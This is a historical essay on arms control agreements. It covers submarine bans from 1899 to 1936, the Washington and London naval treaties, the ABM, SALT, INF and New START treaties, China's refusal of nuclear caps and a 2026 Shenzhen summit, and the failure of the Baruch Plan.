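At the Washington conference on naval limits, the United States first proposed limiting itself and Britain to 90,000 tons of submarines each and Japan to 54,000. Britain asked for a complete ban instead. Lord Lee, the head of its navy ministry, offered to scrap what he called the world's largest submarine fleet, 100 vessels totalling 80,000 tons, if the other powers did the same.

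Lee argued that submarines were a poor defence for small powers. He said that millions of British and American troops had crossed the sea without losing a man to submarines, except on hospital ships, and that submarines worked only against merchant ships. But he admitted that Britain had kept an average of 3,000 surface craft at work against submarines, while Germany rarely had more than nine or ten operating at once in the Atlantic approaches. A country with a weak navy might well have taken those figures as a reason to build submarines.

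Admiral de Bon replied for France that submarines had proved themselves against warships and could still do useful work against merchant ships while obeying the law. They suited countries without a large navy, he argued, because a state could buy many for far less than the cost of battleships. He said France needed at least 90,000 tons of submarines, almost three times what it had. This meant about ninety boats, of which only fifteen or twenty could be at sea together.

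The former prime minister Arthur Balfour, speaking for Britain, suspected that the French fleet was meant for use against British trade. He asked what good the fleet would do against Germany, the enemy France said it feared. If Germany rebuilt its submarines, he argued, France would need the Royal Navy's protection, as it had in the last war. The French delegates indignantly rejected the accusation. De Bon's praise of the submarine as a raider of merchant ships gave Balfour some grounds for suspicion, whatever French planners intended.

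The American delegation sided against a ban, and Italy and Japan also thought submarines useful for defence. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, then proposed a lower cap of 60,000 tons for Britain and the United States, while the other three navies would keep their current submarine tonnage. Britain accepted. Japan held out for its original 54,000 tons, and Italy wanted parity with France. Albert Sarraut, for France, refused anything below 90,000, arguing that his country had just accepted an inferior position in battleships and could not give up submarines too.

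### London, 1930

By 1927 the United States had changed its mind and said it would accept a ban. It joined Britain in proposing one at the London conference of 1930. The British navy minister, A. V. Alexander, argued for the ban on grounds of humanity, the submarine's offensive character, disarmament, cost and the danger to crews. The five navies had lost at least 570 men in submarine accidents since 1918. On cost, he stressed the savings on destroyers and other defences against submarines, which would have helped Britain more than France.

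The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, argued that a country with submarines would be strongly, perhaps irresistibly, tempted to misuse them. Georges Leygues, the French navy minister, answered that any barbarity was the fault of the users, not the vessel. He asked whether submarines had to disappear because they disturbed the traditions of surface ships. France needed them, he said, to scout for its smaller fleet and to protect its routes to its colonies. Admiral Takarabe made a similar case for Japan, whose scattered islands needed an inexpensive defence.

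| State | The Hague, 1899 | Washington, 1921–22 | London, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | For a ban, if the great powers agreed | For | For |
| United States | Against | Against | For |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| Italy | For, if unanimous | Against | Willing, if all naval powers agreed and cut other arms drastically |
| Japan | For, if unanimous | Against | Against |

Self-interest probably mattered more to Britain than humanitarian concern. Mallison quotes a British writer, Thuillier, who in 1936 urged his readers to keep the two apart. Thuillier wrote that a ban would be a great advantage to Britain because submarines restricted its battle fleets and had nearly defeated the country. France's argument that submarines were for defence deserves the same suspicion, since they had been most effective against merchant ships.

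The conference did agree on some limits. Britain, the United States and Japan each accepted a ceiling of 52,000 tons of submarines, but France and Italy refused any limit on their total submarine tonnage. All five powers agreed to build no submarines above 2,000 tons, except for three each. When Britain raised the idea of a ban again in 1935, a French admiral said that the question "should be buried forever".

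### From a ban to a use rule

Unable to agree on a ban, governments turned to limiting how submarines could fight. The public wanted limits. According to a count cited by Watts, the American delegation at Washington received 400,000 letters and telegrams favouring restraints on submarines and 4,000 favouring their free use.

The American delegate Elihu Root drafted a treaty that held submarines to the old rules for stopping and searching merchant ships. If a submarine could not follow them, it had to let the ship go. Anyone who broke the rules could be tried as if for piracy, even if he had acted under orders. Mallison sees this as an attempt to do indirectly what the conference had just refused to do directly. All five delegations approved the text in 1922, but all five countries had to ratify it before it could enter into force. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*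 reports that four did and France did not, so the treaty never took effect.

The London treaty of 1930 repeated the rule without the piracy clause. A warship or submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Not all the signatories had ratified the treaty, so a separate protocol restated the rule in 1936 and let other states accept it. According to Hoffman's *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare*, the protocol bound 48 nations. France even helped to enforce the rule. In 1937, after unidentified submarines attacked neutral ships during the Spanish Civil War, France, Britain and seven other states agreed at Nyon to counterattack any submarine that did so in the Mediterranean.

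But none of these texts solved the practical problem. The rule still required a submarine to expose itself to ships that could shoot or ram it. Merchant ships now also carried radios, so even an unarmed ship could report a submarine's position and call in warships or aircraft.

Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rules on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of ship, including those that used their radios when stopped. Germany gradually dropped its restrictions. The United States, which had drafted the 1922 rules, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Watts finds that no major naval power kept to the protocol. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had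 violated it but did not punish him for it. States have made no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service*.

### What separated success from failure

Military rank explains fairly well which states wanted each ban. The clearest evidence comes from states that changed sides. The United States defended privateering while the practice threatened British trade, and offered to renounce it as soon as Confederate privateers threatened American trade. Germany was ready to ban submarines in 1899, when it was investing in a surface fleet, but relied on them once the Royal Navy had blockaded it. Rank doesn't explain why the United States opposed a ban on submarines in 1921, when it was building the largest navy in the world. And states risked little by supporting a ban in 1899 if they had made their support conditional on unanimous agreement,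 which they had little reason to expect.

Disruptiveness alone cannot explain the results, because privateers and submarines both threatened Britain's trade and command of the sea, yet only the ban on privateering took hold. That ban succeeded partly because Britain's 1856 concession on neutral trade won over states that valued such trade and had little use for privateers, though it did not win over the United States, the most important challenger.

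Britain's offer on submarines was much less attractive. Britain would have sacrificed little by scrapping its own submarines if every rival did the same, because it had the most to gain from their abolition. France would have lost its cheapest naval weapon and received nothing in return. Italy said it would agree if other armaments were cut drastically, but the other powers did not take up the proposal. We cannot know whether a better offer would have persuaded France, which also rejected limits that would have let it keep its existing submarines.

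The American refusal to join the 1856 ban on privateering also mattered less than France's later refusal to ban submarines. American privateers would have depended on foreign ports, which other governments could close to them, whereas French submarines could return to French bases. France could therefore defeat a submarine ban by itself.

States that gave up privateers could still send their navies after enemy merchant ships, and Prussia showed how easily a government could bring private ships under naval command. France had no similarly priced substitute for the submarine, and the United States had none for its privateers in 1856. The United States would therefore probably have refused to give them up even without a quarrel over neutral rights.

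The difficulty of obeying the rules explains the collapse of the 1936 protocol better than it explains the earlier refusals to ban submarines. A government could comply with a ban on privateers by issuing no licences, and with a ban on submarines by building none. The submarine ban would have been harder to verify. In 1914 and 1915, American firms secretly shipped submarine sections to Canada for assembly, and Mallison infers that a ban would have needed international inspection. But none of the objections he records from the conferences concerned inspection. The delegates who refused a ban said they needed submarines, which is evidence against the view that rivals fail to agree mainly because they cannot check on each other.

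Effectiveness is the hardest explanation to separate from rank. Everyone knew by 1921 what submarines could do, while privateering had been in decline for decades by 1856, so a sceptic could say that states kept the better weapon. The best evidence against that is the 1899 vote, in which nine states refused to ban submarines when they had hardly been tried. Several of those states said openly that submarines would help weaker navies. They were also judging how useful submarines were likely to be, but submarines were disruptive because they were useful to the weak against the strong. In both cases the states that stood to gain the most from the weapon refused to give it up, as Watts would expect, though in 1856 their refusal was not enough to save privateering.

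## Caps between rivals: battleships, missile defences and nuclear arsenals

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, France insisted on a large submarine force but accepted a battleship fleet one third the size of Britain's. Governments ranked navies by their battleships, so capping each country's battleships also ranked the navies in writing. Fifty years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar limits on missile defences and nuclear missiles.

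### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned battleships bigger than any that had fought in it. The United States had the industry to outbuild the other two, although Congress was reluctant to pay. Japan was already spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. Britain could not afford another race, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers), finished or unfinished, if Britain and Japan scrapped 36 between them.

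The World and Japan Database's *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) reproduces the articles that came out of the talks. They set these ceilings on total tonnage:

| State | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
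| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches. The five states had to abandon their building programmes and could then build capital ships only to replace old ones. They also promised not to build oversized warships for other countries or transfer their own warships to foreign navies, which would have been easy ways around the caps.

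The negotiators worked out the balance almost ship by ship. Hughes's plan would have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Japan insisted on keeping. Japan kept it and scrapped older ships instead, according to the enthusiast site Naval Gazing (2018). In exchange, the United States finished two battleships that were more than 90 percent complete, and Britain, which had none under construction, gained the right to build two.

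### Why Japan accepted third place

Many Japanese naval officers wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, not 60. They believed that a fleet needed to be about 1.5 times the size of the defending one to attack with confidence. The American fleet would be 1.67 times the size of Japan's under a 60 percent limit, but only 1.43 times under a 70 percent limit.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, considered what would happen without a treaty. He saw that limits on Japan would also force the Americans to cut their fleet, making it less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan began the talks with 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but an economy only 18 percent as large, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. If both countries built as many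 ships as they could afford, Japan would fall much further behind. A ratio of 60 percent was therefore slightly better than Japan's current position and far better than its likely future one. Katō's chief naval aide agreed that American industry could build almost without limit, but concluded that Japan had to prepare as thoroughly as possible for an inevitable war.

American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent, so Hughes could hold firm. But Japan won a concession. In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new naval bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, or to expand the repair yards and coastal defences already there. The article covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but exempted Hawaii, Singapore and Japan's home islands. An American fleet sent against Japan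 would have to fight more than 3,000 miles from its nearest major base. According to Weapons and Warfare, the clause made Japan the dominant military power in the western Pacific.

The United States thus secured the deal by conceding military strength to its challenger, which is usually risky for a leading power. The deal worked because naval rank depended on location as well as the number of ships, so the United States could share first place worldwide while Japan was strongest near its own coast.

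### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty limited cruisers, the next largest class of warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could have. The major navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. Talks at Geneva in 1927 failed to produce a limit on numbers. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones.

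The London treaty of 1930 finally capped cruisers and destroyers for Britain, the United States and Japan. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. All five powers agreed not to start replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows. Japan's naval staff was furious with the government for accepting the terms. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year.

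The Washington treaty fixed the ranking of navies in battleships, but it also encouraged them to build aircraft carriers, which would soon matter more. It classed existing carriers as experimental, so that states could replace them at any age, and it let each navy convert two capital ships due to be scrapped into large carriers. The United States and Japan both did. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, had begun as capital ships.

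In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty two years later. At another London conference it demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States, and it walked out in January 1936 when they refused. Britain, France and the United States then signed a new treaty with an "escalator clause" that, according to Scharre and Lamberth, would raise the limits if Japan stayed out. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

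Katō's forecast came true in 1940, when Congress authorised an expansion of the American navy by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match.

Although the limits lasted only 14 years, the treaty was deep in Downs and colleagues' sense. Three governments scrapped existing ships and cancelled others under construction. Coe and Vaynman find that the great powers spent less on large warships for more than a decade, even as they spent on other arms. Espionage was enough to check compliance, although the British navy ministry expected its spies to miss small amounts of extra tonnage.

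### How missile defence threatened retaliation

Nuclear rivals had an unusual reason to limit missile defences. Each superpower relied on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A defence too weak to stop a full attack could still stop much of the retaliation from the weapons that survived a first strike.

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The victim could still fire 100 missiles back, which should be enough to deter the attack. If the attacker also had interceptors that could stop 80 warheads, only 20 of those 100 would get through. The same interceptors would be nearly useless against a full attack of 1,000, because 920 warheads would still get through. In a crisis, the side with interceptors therefore has more reason to strike first, and its rival has more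 reason to strike before it does.

Missile defence also drives up the number of missiles. A country that would lose nine in ten of its missiles in a first strike needs 1,000 to be sure of landing 100 warheads in retaliation. If the attacker has interceptors that can stop 80 warheads, 180 missiles have to survive, so the country has to build 1,800.

The Soviet Union, which began installing interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s, did not accept this reasoning at first. When American defence secretary Robert McNamara argued for limits in 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. The Soviet position changed as the United States prepared its own defence with technology that Soviet leaders had reason to fear. In 1969 the American system survived in the Senate by a single vote, so President Nixon could not count on Congress to pay for a large one.

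The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. Each could defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The treaty banned nationwide defences, as well as interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side would use its own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota and shut the system down in 1976, within months of completing it.

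### Launchers capped, warheads free

In the same month, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Either side could add submarine missile launchers up to a ceiling, but only if it retired older launchers. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

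The omission mattered because both countries could multiply their warheads without adding launchers. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send warheads to several targets. American planners had valued MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but the ABM Treaty removed most of that need.

MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose again that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker must use all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 500 of its rival's. With three on each, it can destroy all 1,000 of its rival's missiles with 667 of its own and keep 333 in reserve.

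Both governments proposed restricting MIRVs in 1970, but each proposal favoured the country that made it. The United States had tested MIRVs since 1968 and was about to deploy them, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested any. The Americans proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. The testing ban would have stopped the Soviet programme before its first test. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have let them catch up while American production was halted.

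Verification was also a real obstacle, because satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. It is hard to say which problem mattered more without records of what each government would have accepted if inspection had been easy. But Washington risked little by demanding inspections if it expected Moscow to refuse.

Both sides more than doubled their strategic warheads during the 1970s. The American lead did not last, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads each. By the end of the decade, many Americans feared that a Soviet strike could destroy their missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had run the talks for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

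### Stability or advantage?

The usual account is that the superpowers made these treaties to increase stability by making a first strike less tempting. The ABM Treaty fits that account, but the freedom to build MIRVs fits it badly because MIRVs increased the danger the treaty was supposed to reduce.

Maurer puts more weight on the pursuit of advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's summary, he argues that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union had the advantage. SALT supports this argument. The Soviet Union was quickly adding land-based launchers, while the United States had stopped adding them. A freeze on launchers therefore restrained the Soviet Union more, and the United States could still improve its missiles' accuracy and fit them with MIRVs.

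The limits on missile defence are less convincing evidence for Maurer's argument, because the United States was probably ahead in that technology. A defender of the argument could answer that Congress might have cancelled the American system anyway. Nixon would then have traded away something he was likely to lose, much as Clarendon may have done with Britain's maritime claims in 1856.

The Soviet Union also had reasons to sign. It kept its larger number of launchers, removed the prospect of a nationwide American missile defence, and won recognition as the equal of the United States. Each government could think it had done well because the two valued different things. The American Senate was unhappy with the unequal numbers and insisted that any later treaty set equal levels. SALT II, signed in 1979, did so. The United States never ratified it, though both countries largely kept to its limits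 for several years.

The two accounts are compatible, because one treaty can serve both purposes. If Maurer is right about Washington's motives, his evidence counts against the idea that governments concerned about their rank won't agree to limits. A government that wants to stay ahead may accept a cap because it expects the competition to move to an area where it has the advantage.

### Destroying deployed missiles

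Most of these agreements limited what states could build next, but the INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of modern missiles that they had already deployed. It covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

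President Reagan proposed eliminating the main missiles in this class in 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds in place and the United States had not yet deployed its own. The Soviet Union refused. American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in 1983, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. The American Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in roughly ten minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles covered by the treaty could not reach most of the United States. Moscow gave up more missiles than Washington did, but the treaty removed a threat to Soviet territory in exchange for removing one to America's allies.

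The treaty also fits Maurer's argument, because it did not limit missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and the United States was strong in both. A dispute over missile defence nearly prevented the treaty. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a new missile defence. The following year Gorbachev agreed to settle the intermediate-range missiles separately.

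### How the treaties ended

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush wanted a defence against countries with a few missiles, such as North Korea, and Russia was by then too weak to threaten a serious arms race. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), an annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Russia has since used an intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, with conventional warheads against Ukraine and deployed it in Belarus.

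That left New START, which Russia and the United States had signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. Before the treaty expired in February 2026, President Putin offered to observe those limits for at least another year, though without the treaty's monitoring. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*.

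The two sides did not reach an agreement. On New START's last day, Trump said he would replace it with a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Albertson, 2026, *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in an interview for *A New Strategic Reality* (Zubenko, 2026) that Washington had still not replied to the Russian offer at the end of March. But *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis from Portal Obronny, says that Trump rejected the offer.

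### China's refusal

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The figures below for each country's total and deployed warheads also come from SIPRI, as LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026) reports. The usable stockpile excludes retired warheads awaiting disposal. The US figure for it comes from a Council on Foreign Relations count that Portal Obronny cites.

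| State | All warheads | Usable stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | about 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | about 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 34 |

These are estimates, and they are becoming less certain. Kristensen and Korda point out that the end of New START cut off the official figures that Russia and the United States published under it.

The Pentagon expects China's growing arsenal to reach 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Even then it would be only about a quarter the size of today's American or Russian stockpile (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*). But Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either rival, although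 many may be empty.

Trump has wanted a three-way agreement since his first term, and China has refused since 2019. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who called the demand unreasonable and unrealistic. China argues that the two largest nuclear powers must make deep cuts before it accepts limits. It proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023. China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

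The argument about size has some merit. A freeze at current numbers would make China's inferiority permanent, while equality would require the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to a fraction of their size, which neither is considering. Portal Obronny argues that secrecy is a deeper obstacle. A country that promises not to strike first needs enough of its weapons to survive an attack, and if its arsenal is small, it protects them partly by hiding them. The data exchanges and inspections that a treaty needs would help an enemy find them.

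Missile defence makes the problem worse for a small arsenal. If a surprise attack destroyed nine tenths of each country's usable warheads, China would have about 62 left and the United States about 370. A defence that could stop 60 would nearly eliminate China's retaliation but reduce America's by only a sixth. This helps explain why China joined Russia in May 2026 in condemning Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence. The South China Morning Post's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat* reports that the two countries warned in their statement of serious harm to international security.

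Portal Obronny concludes that no offer will change China's position while it combines a small force with its promise, but that may be too strong. Kristensen and Korda think that China's new missile deployments and the early-warning system it is developing are meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate. If they succeed, China will depend less on secrecy and might find inspections easier to accept, though it could also keep building.

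### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They talked in private for about 70 minutes, according to El Nuevo Día's *Trump, Xi y Putin mantienen inusuales conversaciones sobre riesgos nucleares* (2026). They then issued a four-point declaration, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. In the fourth point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but agreed to no cuts, caps or dates.

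At the meeting, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders have used almost the same words since 1999, and China gives up little by holding this position while its rivals have no intention of disarming. Trump was franker, saying, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them" (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). Xi also proposed regular high-level meetings and a channel for communicating in a crisis.

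The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" is probably a poor guide to whether limits will come. Reagan and Gorbachev adopted it in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later, but China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France issued it in January 2022 and no arms control followed. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* argues for optimism on other grounds, because China has now joined a nuclear dialogue that did not exist in February.

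Confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon, are the most likely next step. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two. A more ambitious idea is for all three to observe New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would probably stay under it even if it put a missile in every launcher. An equal ceiling would give China the formal parity that Japan failed to get in 1936, but it would barely constrain China.

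### When rivals accept a cap

Battleships were expensive and easy to count well before 1921, yet Britain and Germany could not agree to limit them before the First World War. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in 1912, the Germans wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war, and Britain would not give one. Weapons are clearly easier to limit when they are expensive and easy to count, but those features cannot resolve a larger dispute between rivals.

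Rough equality seems to help too. The Soviet Union rejected the American freeze proposal of 1964, when it was far behind in intercontinental missiles, but accepted a freeze in 1972, when it had more land-based launchers than the United States. Satellites had also improved by then, so we cannot tell from this case which change mattered more. The two countries did not limit MIRVs, in which they were neither equal nor able to count each other's weapons.

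Whether rivals are equal when they sign may matter less than how each expects to fare in an arms race. Japan accepted 60 percent of American battleship tonnage in 1922 because its fleet was large for its economy and it expected to fall behind if the race went on. China's nuclear arsenal is small for its economy, so it can expect to gain on its rivals by waiting, and its refusal to accept a cap today is unsurprising. The two cases suggest that a cap appeals most to states that think their rank has peaked or that cannot afford to defend it.

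The United States in 1921 doesn't fit that description, since it could probably have won the naval race. It accepted parity with Britain because Congress did not want to pay for a larger fleet. Fear of cost can therefore persuade a rising state, as well as a declining one, to accept limits. Trump has talked of asking China and Russia to join the United States in halving military budgets, but all three countries are still modernising their nuclear forces.

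These agreements count against Watts's claim that disruptive weapons nearly always escape control, although none of them abolished the battleship or the nuclear missile. They also required agreement among only a few states. Only two countries had to agree on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, and the INF Treaty ended partly because China, which was not bound by it, expanded its forces. Any new cap has to satisfy three powers with very different arsenals.

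China would probably need compensation to accept a lower ceiling than its rivals, as Japan received in the Pacific fortification clause. Limits on American missile defence would be an obvious form of compensation, and Portal Obronny reports that China has made it a condition that the United States give up such defences. Trump is instead going ahead with the Golden Dome missile defence system.

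## Nuclear and biological weapons: keeping equalizing weapons from others

The leaders who met at Shenzhen did not agree to limit their own nuclear arsenals, but they promised to discuss how to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A small nuclear force can protect a weak state from a much stronger one, and biological weapons once looked like a cheaper way to do the same. The first American plan to stop the bomb from spreading was more ambitious, because the United States, then the only country with the bomb, would eventually have given up its own.

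### The Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Stalin had just agreed to a United Nations commission on controlling atomic energy, and a State Department committee asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, what the United States should propose to it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the consultants did not trust inspection alone, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would start far ahead of the others.

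President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch made it harsher. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need only twelve months.

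Baruch also explained that the authority's ownership of dangerous plants would make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run them, any other such plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out whether its owner wanted electricity or bombs.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a very different plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
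|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of uranium and thorium | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Disposal once the control system works | Destruction within three months |
| Plants able to make bomb material | An international authority runs them | Governments keep them |
| Oversight | The authority's own inspectors | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each state's own laws |

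Baruch emphasized the veto most, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value, since the only real response to a serious violation would have been war. The order of the steps mattered more, because Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits early on, while the United States went on making bombs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

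Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected to the order of these steps. He observed that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away after the early stages having given up very little. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because it required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone knew whether the controls would work.

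The Soviet Union later moved a little towards inspection. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes an October 1946 letter in which a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but placed them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, its abstention effectively ended the plan. According to a US Energy Department history on OSTI, the Soviets justified abstaining by saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

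### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. American forces were leaving Europe, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

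Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and expected to catch up. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

Japan accepted a lower rank in battleships in 1922 because it expected to fall further behind without a treaty. In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had that reason to accept limits on nuclear weapons. The Americans expected to stay ahead and the Soviets expected to catch up, so both thought they could do better by waiting.

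Secrecy was also an obstacle. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners struggled to find targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. Inspections would have shown them where those facilities were. The talks also risked revealing how few bombs the United States had. These risks illustrate Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both governments.

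It is unclear whether rank or secrecy did more to defeat the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe list several remote possibilities that might have allowed a deal. Two concern rank: the Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position, or the two countries might have been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength. But Zaidi and Dafoe stress that this is a single case and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

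Some Americans wanted to preserve the monopoly by force. Several generals favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the United States to threaten one. Truman did not try force. The public was tired of war, the air force had few bombs and poor intelligence, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe in response. The United States could not stop another great power from getting the bomb by any means it was willing to use, but stopping smaller countries looked much easier.

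### A treaty between unequal parties

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and diplomats expected many more countries to follow. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its members into two classes. States that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else get them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to show that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

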